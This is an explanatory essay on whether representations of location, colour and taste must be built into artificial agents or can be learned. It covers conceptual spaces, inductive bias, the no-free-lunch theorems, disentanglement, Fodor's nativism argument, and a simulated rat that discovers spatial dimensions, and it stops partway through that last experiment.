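# Innate and learned primitives in artificial agents: whether location, colour and taste must be built in

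## What "built in" means for a machine

A primitive is a representation that an animal or artificial agent uses to build others but does not build from simpler ones. It is innate, or built in, if the agent has it before learning from its own experience, whether evolution or a designer put it there, and otherwise it is learned. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) compares innate primitives to the basic operations of a programming language, which the programmer combines but does not have to write. Nativism is the view that much of what a mind has is innate, and empiricism is the view that little is. The dispute goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and anyone who builds a learning machine takes a position in it, if only by default.

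Suppose a fruit-handling robot has a camera, a probe that measures sugar and acid, and joints whose angles give the position of its gripper. When it picks up a plum, it records a colour, a taste and a location. Before it touched any fruit, an engineer had decided that the camera would return three numbers for each pixel, that the probe would ignore the gases a ripening plum gives off, and that the software would express positions in centimetres from the robot's base. The robot may then learn that dark plums are sweet. It is a separate and harder question whether the robot could have learned to represent colours, tastes or places at all from less prepared signals.

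### Quality dimensions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors (2004) supplies a vocabulary for this in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*. A quality dimension is a respect in which things can be judged more or less alike, such as temperature, weight, pitch, or the height, width and depth of ordinary space. Each has a geometry. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero, and colour takes three dimensions. For taste, he describes a model by the psychologist Hans Henning, who put salty, sour, sweet and bitter at the corners of a tetrahedron and speculated that any taste mixes only three of them, so that every taste lies on the surface. Other models have more than four basic tastes, and Gärdenfors leaves the choice open. In all these spaces distance stands for dissimilarity, so orange is nearer to yellow than to blue, and the taste of a walnut is nearer to that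 of a hazelnut than to that of popcorn.

One or more such dimensions make up a conceptual space, and Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts are convex regions of it, meaning that if two colours both count as orange, so does every colour between them. Which things a learner can easily group therefore depends on the dimensions it has. Fruit colour varies with ripeness, so ripe plums lie close together in the space of a robot with a colour camera, and a few examples may be enough for it to separate them from unripe ones. In the space of a robot that can only weigh plums, ripe and unripe ones are mixed together.

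According to Gärdenfors, the sensory dimensions, and probably ordinary space, are innate or develop very early, because an animal with a poor representation of space would have had trouble finding food and avoiding danger. He also cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that learning cannot start without some innate sense of what resembles what. Other dimensions are learned later. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the container, and learn to separate the two at about five. Newton distinguished mass from weight with very little help from the senses, and people since have had to learn the distinction from his mechanics.

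Gärdenfors cautions that no sharp line separates innate from learned dimensions. At birth, the nervous system is already prepared for the structure of many sensory dimensions, but their exact geometry settles only after the animal is exposed to stimuli. Neural networks also combine built-in and learned structure. An engineer chooses the type of network and the number of layers, training sets the connection strengths, and any colour space that forms in the network depends on both.

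We can look up what a machine contained before its training began. Biologists have no such record for organisms, and *Innateness*, by Gross and Rey, reviews the difficulty that biologists and philosophers have had in defining the word. One proposal makes a trait innate if it emerges in every environment within some range. That would include the belief that one has a nose, which people acquire in practically any environment but presumably learn. For machines, the same knowledge can be both learned and built in. If a company trains a vision network on a billion photographs and then installs it in the fruit robot, the network learned what it knows, but that knowledge is built into the robot. It is therefore useful to say which learner one means and when its learning starts.

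### Locke's paper and McCarthy's child

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic statement of the empiricist starting point in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He asks the reader to suppose the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters, without any ideas", and argues that it gets its ideas from experience. Experience consists of sensation, which supplies ideas such as yellow, cold, bitter and sweet, and reflection, the mind's observation of its own operations.

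Locke assumes the mind has a good deal built in, even though he compares it to blank paper. He describes it as "fitted to receive" impressions and also compares it to a mirror, which can neither refuse an image nor make up a new one. Gross and Rey point out that Locke also denied that colours and sounds in external things cause our ideas of them, which may suggest that at least these elementary ideas are innate. Duschinsky (2012), in *Tabula Rasa and Human Nature*, rejects the common belief that the concept of the "tabula rasa" began with Locke's *Essay* and means a child without form.

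Alan Turing (1950) applied the idea to machines. He suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He hoped the child brain would prove to be like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets," but he allowed that one could also give the child machine a complete system of logical inference from the start.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought it a mistake to treat a child's mind as a blank notebook. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) asked what a designer would build into a child or robot to help it cope with the world. Objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them, and they usually move continuously, so a well-designed child would interpret its sensations in those terms from the start. In a talk of the same title, McCarthy (2007) gave a longer list for the robot: a distinction between appearance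 and reality, three-dimensional objects, continuous motion, natural kinds such as lemons whose members share properties still to be discovered, and curiosity with some focus. He said that a billion years of evolution had given babies good prejudices, and that the robot should have them too.

His list leaves unclear what should count as built in, a problem he noticed himself. He wanted a robot that could "honestly" match infants who infer a collision behind a screen, and then wondered what "honestly" would mean. Perhaps, he said, the robot may start with knowledge of collisions and knowledge of hidden objects, but not with knowledge that combines the two.

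### Marcus's formula

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way of keeping such accounts:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representational formats, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In the fruit robot, *a* includes the rule that adjusts the network after each mistake, *r* includes the three colour numbers and the position in centimetres, *k* might be the fact that an unsupported plum falls, and *e* is the fruit it has handled. In a true blank slate, *k* and *r* would be zero and *a* would be some minimal operation, such as adjusting connection strengths in response to reward. Marcus argues that no real system is a blank slate in this sense, and that AI researchers should stop treating small values as a virtue in themselves. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning,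 took the other side in a 2017 debate with him.

The formula has no units, so nobody can use it to measure how much more innate one system is than another. Its terms also sometimes overlap. Marcus counts a game program's method of searching through possible moves as partly algorithm and partly representation. The formula works better as a checklist, which includes many things engineers seldom describe as innate, such as how many layers a network has, what its inputs stand for, how fast it learns, and in what order it sees its examples.

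### Where a designer can put structure

The first choice is which sensors to give the machine. Gärdenfors gives the example of a robot whose inputs are brightness, the delay of a radar echo and the pressure of a mechanical grip. The robot's later learning cannot use any magnitude that these inputs don't carry.

Another thing built into a network is its architecture, meaning which units connect to which and which connections must share the same strength. The best-known example is convolution, in which the network slides one small filter across the whole image, so once it learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect that pattern anywhere. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) matches other common designs to the regularity each one builds in. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, treat every step alike. Attention, in which each element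 of the input draws information from the others according to relevance, treats the elements as an unordered set.

Designers can also add structure through the training data. Augmentation means adding shifted, rotated or otherwise altered copies of the training examples, with their labels unchanged, so that the network learns that the alteration does not matter. The network gets this knowledge from examples, but Marcus still counts it as built in. One program for the board game Go had a special sampling procedure for reflections and rotations of the board, which he describes as arguably a mixture of innate algorithms and innate knowledge, *a* and *k* in his formula. How well augmentation works depends on the architecture. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer (a network built around attention) to classify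 objects given as clouds of 3-D points. It needed only a few altered copies of each object to learn to ignore shifts and changes of scale. Rotations took more copies, and combinations of rotation and shift were harder still. On a second set of shapes, the network did worst with stretching and shearing, even with many copies. When the test shifts were larger than any in training, the transformer was far more accurate than DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately and pools the results. The accuracy of DeepSets fell almost to chance.

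The objective, or what the system gets rewarded or penalised for, is another place to build something in. Turing proposed teaching his child machine partly by reward and punishment, but noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that gets through cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A designer can also add a penalty for some kinds of solution. A common one is proportional to the strength of each connection in the network, which favours solutions that use few connections.

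Finally, a designer can write down explicit rules or coordinates. The programs that mastered Go were given the rules and the layout of the board, whereas an earlier program by the same company, for Atari video games, was given only the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. The fruit robot's coordinates in centimetres are another example, since they provide a three-dimensional space with a fixed origin.

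### Inductive bias and equivariance

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell and finds such biases in architectures, penalties, data augmentation and the order of training examples. Suppose the robot has tasted three plums, with darkness 2, 4 and 6 and sweetness 1, 2 and 3. A straight line through these points predicts a sweetness of 4 for a plum of darkness 8, but other curves through the same points can give any other value. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) formally defines the inductive bias as a smallest set of assumptions *B* such that *B*, the data *D* and the new case *x* together entail the learner's prediction. For the plums, *B* is the assumption that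 sweetness is a straight-line function of darkness, without which the data entail no prediction.

Equivariance is a kind of bias that makes a network's output shift with its input. If the cat in a photograph moves ten pixels to the left, a network that marks where its ears are should move its marks ten pixels to the left too. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x), where f is the network, x is the image and g is the shift. A network that only has to answer "cat" should give the same answer after the shift, so f(g·x) = f(x). This is called invariance.

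Convolution is a textbook case of built-in structure, but the shift-equivariance it provides is only an approximation of what its designers had in mind. *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* (2022) gives the example of a one-dimensional image of four pixels, 0, 0, 1, 1, and a filter that detects the edge in the middle. If the scene shifts by half a pixel, the camera records 0, 0, 0.5, 1, and the same filter returns zero everywhere. Networks also shrink their internal images, often by keeping every second value. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) explains that this may preserve shifts by an even number of pixels but not by an odd number. A ten-pixel shift, for example, becomes a five-pixel shift after one halving, and the next halving cannot divide that evenly.

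### Three senses of "cannot be learned"

People who argue that something must be built in often say that a system could not learn it. This claim can mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

"Built in" can mean that the data do not contain the information needed to learn something. A camera that records only brightness gives the same reading for a red plum and a green one of equal brightness, and more photographs will not help. Nativists about the human mind make a related claim, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. As Cain puts it in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, the argument is that if some body of knowledge routinely appears before a child could plausibly have had the experience needed to learn it, the knowledge must be innate. A single system that learns the same thing from the same data refutes such a claim.

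Or it can mean that the data contain the information only under some assumption, as with the three plums. All generalisation depends on assumptions in this way. The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning show that no learner does best on every possible problem, so every learner that generalises has some preference among the patterns that fit. Nativists sometimes take too much from this, because the bias a learner needs may be as general as a preference for smooth functions, which is far from an innate idea of space or colour. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that the success of deep learning undermines an old argument, made from Plato to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that nativism must be true because nobody could give a workable account of learning. It adds that this success does not show that human minds start without biases specific to particular subjects.

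In the remaining sense, something must be built in because learning it would take too long, require too much data or kill the learner, even though the information is available. Marcus's example is a newborn ibex on a cliff face, which could die while learning by trial and error. McCarthy objected to the blank slate for a similar reason. He bet that inferring three-dimensional objects from nothing would take a long time, which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

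Building a symmetry into a network is usually expected to reduce the number of training examples it needs. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, explain that a rotated molecule is an entirely different input to a network that reads raw coordinates, so the network has to relearn the same chemistry in many orientations. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) tested this expectation by training two versions of one network on varying amounts of data about small molecules, one with rotational symmetry built in and one that learned it from randomly rotated copies. The built-in version improved faster as the data grew, but the other version was sometimes more accurate with the least data, where built-in knowledge would be expected to help most. Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence conflicting and advise against any general rule.

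## Arguments that some primitives cannot be learned

Several people have tried to show, without studying any particular animal or machine, that a learner must start with something built in. Quine and Fodor gave philosophical arguments. Two other arguments rest on mathematical theorems, one about prediction and one about recovering the separate factors, such as position and colour, that produce a set of images. All four give some reason to believe this, but none by itself shows that colour, taste or place must be built in.

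### Quine: learning needs a sense of likeness

In "Natural Kinds", an essay of 1969, Quine considers an animal that has received a reward for responding to a red circle. Afterwards it responds to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, because it finds the ellipse more like the circle. What it learned from the reward depended on what already seemed alike to it. The argument runs as follows:

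1. To learn from an experience, a creature must treat some new things as more like the old ones than other new things are.
2. A creature with no sense of likeness would find all things equally alike and equally different, so it could not learn.
3. A creature can learn new ways of judging likeness, but by premise 1 it needs an earlier sense of likeness to do so.
4. Therefore some sense of likeness comes before all learning.

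Quine's own conclusion, which Gärdenfors quotes, is that these spacings of qualities "cannot themselves all be learned; some must be innate."

Quine's argument is hard to fault, but its conclusion is weak. It shows that a learner must start with some standard of likeness, but not which one. Suppose one pigeon judges likeness only by colour and another only by shape, and a trainer rewards both for pecking at a red circle. The colour pigeon will then peck at a red triangle and ignore a blue circle, and the shape pigeon will do the reverse. Both have learned something, and both meet Quine's requirement. So does a robot that compares two photographs by adding up the differences between their pixel values, though this is a poor standard for a robot that handles fruit. It would rate a picture of a dark plum on the left of a pale table as more like a picture of the empty table than like a picture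 of the same plum on the right, because the two plum pictures differ in two places and the other pair in only one.

The philosophy paper *Simple Colours* opens with Quine's remark that colour is "king in our innate quality space", though of little importance in the universe at large. This is a claim about humans and needs evidence about them. In a passage that the blog Evolving Thoughts reproduces, Quine says that our sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, and that it changes as we mature, until we judge likeness partly by scientific theory.

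McCarthy doubted that colour came first. His *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) is mostly about a different puzzle in Quine's essay, which comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Seeing a black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", and a green leaf is an instance of this, so a green leaf ought to support the claim about ravens too. McCarthy thought AI had to solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and that it should evade this one by copying babies, whose language is too poor to state the version about things that are not black. A robot could likewise frame its generalisations in a restricted logic, where a sentence does not always have a reversed and negated equivalent, and keep full logic for reasoning about sentences in the restricted one. He left open how much the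 restricted logic should contain.

McCarthy accepted that a baby has built-in prejudices about which similarities matter, but he disagreed with Quine about what they are. Children learn colour words late, despite their parents' efforts, and find "apple" easier than "yellow", so he suspected that telling one object from another is either innate or learned long before language. He also mentioned work suggesting that the division into colours is itself innate and children need only learn the names. If so, the late learning of colour words is evidence about naming and leaves open how infants see. Quine's argument is compatible with both answers, so it cannot settle the matter.

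### No free lunch

A learner needs some bias, but it might be very general. People who think the bias must be specific to the problem often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which are mainly the work of David Wolpert.

Suppose the fruit robot describes plums by three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of plum. It has tasted seven of them.

| Dark | Soft | Large | Sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
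| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | not yet tasted |

The rules "sweet if it has at least two of the features" and "sweet if it has exactly two" both fit all seven tastings, but the first predicts that the last kind is sweet and the second predicts that it is not.

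Each of the eight kinds could be sweet or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible worlds. The seven tastings can come out in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and each outcome leaves exactly two worlds standing, which differ only in the eighth plum. Whatever the robot predicts, it is right in one of them and wrong in the other. Over all 256 worlds, any robot is therefore right 128 times. This includes a perverse robot that looks for the most obvious pattern and bets against it. The argument for built-in structure goes on from there:

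1. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling things, every learner is right half the time about the cases it has not seen.
2. Actual learners do better than this on actual problems.
3. So a successful learner has a bias that suits its problems, and that bias did not come from the data.
4. Seeing, tasting and finding one's way are different problems, so each needs its own built-in bias.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) supports the general form of premise 1 by comparing two ways of choosing a learning method. Cross-validation, a common practice, holds back some of the training data and chooses the method that predicts it best, while anti-cross-validation chooses the method that predicts it worst. If each prediction counts simply as right or wrong, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation on as many possible targets as it does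 worse.

The theorem concerns only unseen cases. A robot that remembers tasting seven of the eight kinds of plum will get 7.5 out of 8 right on average when it later faces all eight. The result also depends on how answers are scored. Wolpert notes that learners can really differ when the score is, for example, the square of the error. Suppose "sweet" counts as 1 and "not sweet" as 0. A robot that answers either 0 or 1 for the eighth plum loses 0 in one world and 1 in the other, or 0.5 on average, while a robot that always answers "one half" loses 0.25 in each.

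Steps 1 to 3 hold up well. Wolpert concluded in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who uses a method of generalising in the real world implicitly assumes something about the physical universe. Step 4 is a further claim, and one assumption about the universe might be enough for all the problems in it.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply that labellings should not be averaged as if each were equally likely. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Very few strings are compressible, and the chance that a random one can be shortened by 20 bits or more is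 at most about one in 500,000. Nearly all labellings therefore lack any pattern that could be learned, so it is no surprise that learning fails when all of them are averaged. Goldblum and colleagues found that real data are different. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and ordinary tables of data, and the result was usually far shorter than a random labelling would allow.

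They then looked for the matching preference in machine learning models. In one test, they took data tables on topics such as airline delays and ad clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on the resulting images, in which neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still predicted well, without any help from their built-in bias towards local patterns.

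Language models show the preference for simplicity more directly. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned exponentially lower probability to a sequence as the length of its shortest formula increased, and the effect was stronger in larger versions. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text, so it might have learned this preference. But untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random connection strengths, also produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complicated ones. The preference is therefore built in through the architecture, though no engineer wrote it as a rule.

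A designer can also put such a preference in on purpose. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contrasts restrictions, which rule some solutions out, with what he calls soft inductive biases, which only make them less favoured. His example is a curve with many terms, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + ..., which the learner fits by minimising

(misfit to the data) + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

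Because γʲ grows with j, higher-order terms are penalised more heavily. For the three plums whose sweetness rose in step with their darkness, the fitted curve stays close to a straight line, but it can bend if later plums don't fit one. Wilson compared a 15th-order curve of this kind with a plain 15th-order curve and a parabola, on data of varying complexity and quantity. The penalised curve did at least as well as both others throughout. He reports a similar result for molecules, where a network with only a preference for rotational symmetry often did as well as one with the symmetry fixed in its architecture, and did much better when the data had the symmetry only roughly or not at all.

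Goldblum and colleagues argue that the right bias for each problem can also be chosen from data, rather than by hand. If an engineer tried 100 million candidate designs on 20,000 held-out examples and kept the best, there would be a more than 99% chance that its measured error was within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. Few engineers could run this experiment, but the calculation shows that choosing a bias takes surprisingly little evidence.

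This reply is weakened by the fact that simplicity depends on the language used to measure it. In a language that can count features, "at least two" and "exactly two" are equally short, so a preference for simplicity gives no guidance about the eighth plum. In a language with a word for "most", the first rule is shorter. Choosing a language therefore means choosing primitives. The choice matters less as data accumulate, because switching between general-purpose languages changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed amount, but it matters a great deal to an animal that has eaten only seven plums. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure, so existing networks do not favour every simple rule. Still, the no-free-lunch theorem does not establish that ideas of colour or space are innate without further premises about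 what the world is like and how soon the learner has to succeed.

### Which way do the axes point?

Many researchers hoped that a network given enough unlabelled pictures could discover the dimensions along which they vary, such as position, size and hue, and represent each with a separate component of its internal code. Such a code is called disentangled, because a change in one factor of the scene changes one component of the code. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that learning a disentangled code from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions.

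A small example contains most of the idea. A program draws pictures of a single dot. For each picture it picks two independent random numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number z₁ fixes how far left or right the dot lies, and z₂ fixes its hue on a scale from green through yellow to red. Now define two new numbers by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

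w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

w₁ and w₂ each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is 0. For Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so w₁ and w₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers.

Another program can therefore pick w₁ and w₂ at random, compute the position as (w₁ − w₂)/√2 and the hue as (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and draw the dot. It produces the same pictures as the original program, with the same frequencies, but its factors are different. Raising w₁ by 1 moves the dot 0.71 units to the right and makes it 0.71 units redder. A network trained only on the pictures cannot determine which program made them. If it learns position and hue, it has found the factors of one program and mixtures of the factors of the other.

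The theorem generalises this. Let z be a list of d independent factors, with d greater than 1, so that its probability density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) × ... × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, such that

- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere, so that changing any one original factor changes all the new ones;
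- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u, so that the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old.

Gaussian numbers are convenient because their distribution looks the same from every angle, but the result does not depend on that. If position and hue were spread evenly over a square, one could stretch each of them into a Gaussian, rotate, and squeeze them back. The mixture would again fill the square evenly. As an argument about primitives, this becomes:

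1. A method that has only unlabelled pictures can use only which pictures occur and how often.
2. Different sets of factors, thoroughly mixed with respect to one another, can produce the same pictures equally often.
3. The method therefore gives the same answer whichever set is the real one, and it cannot be right for both.
4. So something other than the pictures has to determine which factors the learner uses.

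Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images, and 50 random starting points for each setting. The methods all push the components of the code towards statistical independence, which could not have decided the case of the dot, because both pairs of numbers there are independent. Random starting points and tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without looking at the true factors. They also could not confirm that a disentangled code reduces the number of examples needed for later tasks.

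This last finding is a reason not to overrate the theorem. A robot that describes dots by w₁ and w₂ loses no information. It can recover the position with one subtraction, which it could learn from a handful of labelled dots. The pictures don't determine which axes are primary, much as an agent's behaviour may not determine its preferences when nobody knows how well it pursues them.

There are also several ways around this result, because animals and robots rarely see the world as separate snapshots in random order. Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies only to learners that see nothing but separate samples. They mention earlier methods that exploit known relations between samples, and say that this is not a limiting assumption for video. The dot example shows why the order of the pictures helps. Suppose that in a film the dot's position has a correlation of 0.5 with its position one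 frame earlier. Its hue changes more slowly, with a correlation of 0.9, and neither affects the other. Then the present position does not help predict the next hue. But for the mixed factors, the correlation between w₁ now and w₂ one frame later is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, so a learner that looks for factors that do not predict each other over time can reject the mixture. If position and hue changed at the same speed, this correlation would be zero and the ambiguity would return.

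Actions can also settle the question. If the robot has a lever that pushes the dot sideways, pulling it changes z₁ but not z₂, while it changes both w₁ and w₂. A learner that expects each of its actions to affect as few factors as possible will choose position and hue. Pairs of pictures work in the same way. If the two dots in a pair always share a hue and differ in position, the pictures in each pair differ only in z₁.

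Each of these remedies relies on an assumption, such as that factors evolve separately or that an action affects few of them. None of these assumptions is specific to position or hue. The theorem thus rules out learning these dimensions from unordered pictures alone, but a learner with a body and a sense of time might still work them out from a few general expectations. A preference for simplicity might also help, since the rival program needs an extra step to convert w₁ and w₂ before it can draw. But it needs that step only because someone chose a drawing command that takes position and hue as separate inputs.

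### Fodor: stating the hypothesis

Fodor's argument would apply even to a learner with unlimited data of every kind. He gave several versions between 1975 and 2008, which Joshua Rule and Steven Piantadosi compare in *The end of radical concept nativism*. The core is this:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and test the hypothesis against experience.
2. A learner can form only hypotheses that it can express with the concepts it already has.
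3. A primitive concept cannot be expressed in terms of other concepts.
4. So a learner can form a hypothesis about a primitive concept only if it already has that concept, and nobody can learn one.

In a typical experiment on concept learning, people see shapes of various sizes and colours and work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. Fodor argues that they could already think "small or red" and have only come to believe that "dax" means this, so they have not acquired a concept. The same argument applies to a neural network, since its architecture fixes in advance the range of connection strengths that training can produce.

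A premise that Fodor added in 1981 extends the conclusion to most everyday concepts. Philosophers and psychologists had looked for definitions of these concepts in simpler terms and nearly always failed, so he took most concepts that we express with a single word to be primitive, including CARBURETOR as well as RED. He ended that paper by saying, "I don't expect you to be convinced. I am not convinced myself." In 2008 he went further and denied that anyone could learn even a complex concept such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, because a learner who tests a hypothesis about it must already be able to think it. He still allowed that people might acquire concepts without learning them. On his account, experience leaves them with a typical example, which the brain turns into a concept without any reasoning.

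Rule and Piantadosi reply by asking what the primitives might be. Some very simple systems can carry out any computation that any computer can. One of them, Rule 110, consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for changing their colours. If the mind is a computation and its basic operations are universal in this sense, it could in principle express anything, and nobody would need to learn a concept that had been strictly inexpressible before. This also considerably weakens Premise 3. A letter on a computer screen isn't made of simpler letters, but it is made of bits. Similarly, CARBURETOR may have no definition in terms of other concepts and still consist of simpler operations that are not concepts.

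A mind may be unable in practice to form a concept that it can express in principle. Suppose the fruit robot's camera reports red and green as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and its hypotheses can only compare one of these with a fixed number, as in "red is above 100", and join such comparisons with "and" and "or". The robot's language can express "more red than green" with 255 clauses: either red is above 0 and green is not, or red is above 1 and green is not, and so on up to 254. A robot that could hold only a few symbols at a time would never form this hypothesis.

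As a remedy, Rule and Piantadosi propose chunking, in which a learner names a combination of symbols and then uses the name as a single symbol. In their example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols cannot state a concept that takes six, but if it names two groups of three, it can state the concept with two symbols. In the same way, the robot could name pairs of clauses, then pairs of those pairs, and cover all 255 clauses in eight rounds. Fodor had set memory limits aside as irrelevant to the argument, but for real learners they separate the concepts a learner has from those it could construct only in theory.

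Rule and Piantadosi therefore treat having a concept as a matter of degree. Let T(c) be the information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) the information that the learner must still take from its surroundings to pick it out. The learner possesses the concept to degree T(c) − R(c). Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits, and an ordinary word processor has to get almost all of them from the typist. One with nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts a chapter, needs only the right order, which is log₂(19!), or about 57 bits, so it possesses nearly the whole book. For the concept "more red than green", the robot with its 255 clauses is like the ordinary word processor, and a robot with a built-in comparison of the two numbers is close to the one with buttons.

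An animal's ability can be partly innate and partly learned. The indigo bunting, a migratory bird, finds its way by the stars, but only if it sees the night sky when young. If it grows up in a planetarium with a false sky, it may be disoriented for life. It learns where north is from a few nights of observation, and the rest of the ability seems to be innate. The difference T(c) − R(c) can even be negative, when what the learner starts with hinders learning. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that relativity may be an example for people, who tend to think of space and time as Newton did.

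The psychologist Susan Carey answered Fodor with a case study of number. According to Cain, she holds that infants have innate systems for objects, agents and numerical values, but that the concept of an integer is learned and cannot be defined in terms of those systems. Children first recite "one, two, three" as a list of meaningless sounds. They then match the first few words to sets of one, two and three things, and generalise the match to the rest of the list. Carey calls this bootstrapping. The philosopher Georges Rey objected that children who can make this generalisation must already have been able to express the numbers, so bootstrapping only brings out an ability they already had. Carey replied that the claim that all concepts are innate is "unproblematic, but empty" if having a concept means only being able to arrive at it eventually, since every empiricist would then agree with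 it.

Carey seems right about that, but Fodor's argument does establish that a learner needs a starting stock of operations, which it cannot get by testing hypotheses. The stock could be as small as the rules for black and white squares, in which case colour and place would both be learnable in principle. However, universal operations cannot make up for a missing sensor, and a learner that starts with very little must get nearly all of T(c) from experience. It may not have enough time or memory to do so.

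The four arguments do not all support the same sense of "cannot be learned".

| Argument | Sense of "cannot be learned" that it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quine on likeness | The data are enough only under an assumption | Which standard of likeness comes first |
| Wolpert on no free lunch | The data are enough only under an assumption | Whether one preference for simplicity serves for every problem |
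| Locatello and colleagues on disentangling | The data lack the information, if they are unordered and unlabelled | Whether time, action or paired examples supply it, given an assumption |
| Fodor on hypotheses | The data are enough only if the learner can already express the answer; in practice, learning may cost too much | How small the starting stock can be |

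## Location: a simulated rat that works out it lives in three dimensions

Location is the classic candidate for a built-in dimension. René Descartes held that the idea of extension, of things having length, breadth and depth, is innate and does not come from the senses. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that we must already represent space to experience two things as outside ourselves and next to each other, so we could not have got the idea of space by comparing such experiences. Experiments cannot directly test Kant's claim about what experience presupposes, but they can test a related claim that the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later made about the brain. As *New Approaches to 3D Vision* recounts, they thought that the brain must come equipped to "impose a 3D Euclidean framework on experience", meaning the framework of ordinary school geometry.

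The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought people could discover space through their own movements. Suppose a red ball moves a metre further away. The image on the retina changes, but a person who walks a metre after the ball gets the old image back. If the ball turns blue instead, no step will bring back the red. Poincaré suggested that the idea of space comes from the changes that our own movements can cancel. The same walk cancels the change whether a ball or a cat moved, so the idea does not depend on which objects are around.

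Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, restate this for a naive agent, one with no initial information about its sensors, its body or the space around it. The only distinction it can draw is between sensory changes that happen while it moves its motors and those that happen while it does not. A sensory change counts as spatial if it can happen in both cases. This would explain why we seem to share one space with the objects around us, since the agent and its surroundings have the same role in the test.

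### Three hundred signals in, three hundred out

In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues (2003) tested this on a simulated rat's head. The head has two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers, for a total of 90 sensors. Nine small lights surround it. Sixteen numbers set its posture: six for the position and orientation of the head, three for the direction of each eye, and two for the pupil and eyelids of each eye.

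The algorithm that controls the head has no access to any of this. A random matrix mixes the 90 sensor readings into 300 unlabelled signals, so ears, whiskers and both eyes contribute to each one. The algorithm reads these signals and sets 300 unlabelled output numbers, which another random matrix turns into the 16 posture settings.

It works in three stages:

1. **The world stays still and the rat moves.** The algorithm sends out small random variations on one command and records how the signals change. It then ranks the independent directions of change by size and looks for the point where the size drops to almost nothing. There are 14 such directions. There would be 16, but the pupil and the eyelids of an eye have the same effect, which is to let in more or less light.
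2. **The rat stays still and the world moves.** The algorithm holds its command constant while the lights move about. It finds 27 directions, because each of nine lights can move in three dimensions.
3. **The algorithm compares the two sets.** Together they contain 14 + 27 = 41 directions. If they had nothing in common, they would span 41 dimensions, but they span only 35. The overlap therefore has 41 − 35 = 6 dimensions.

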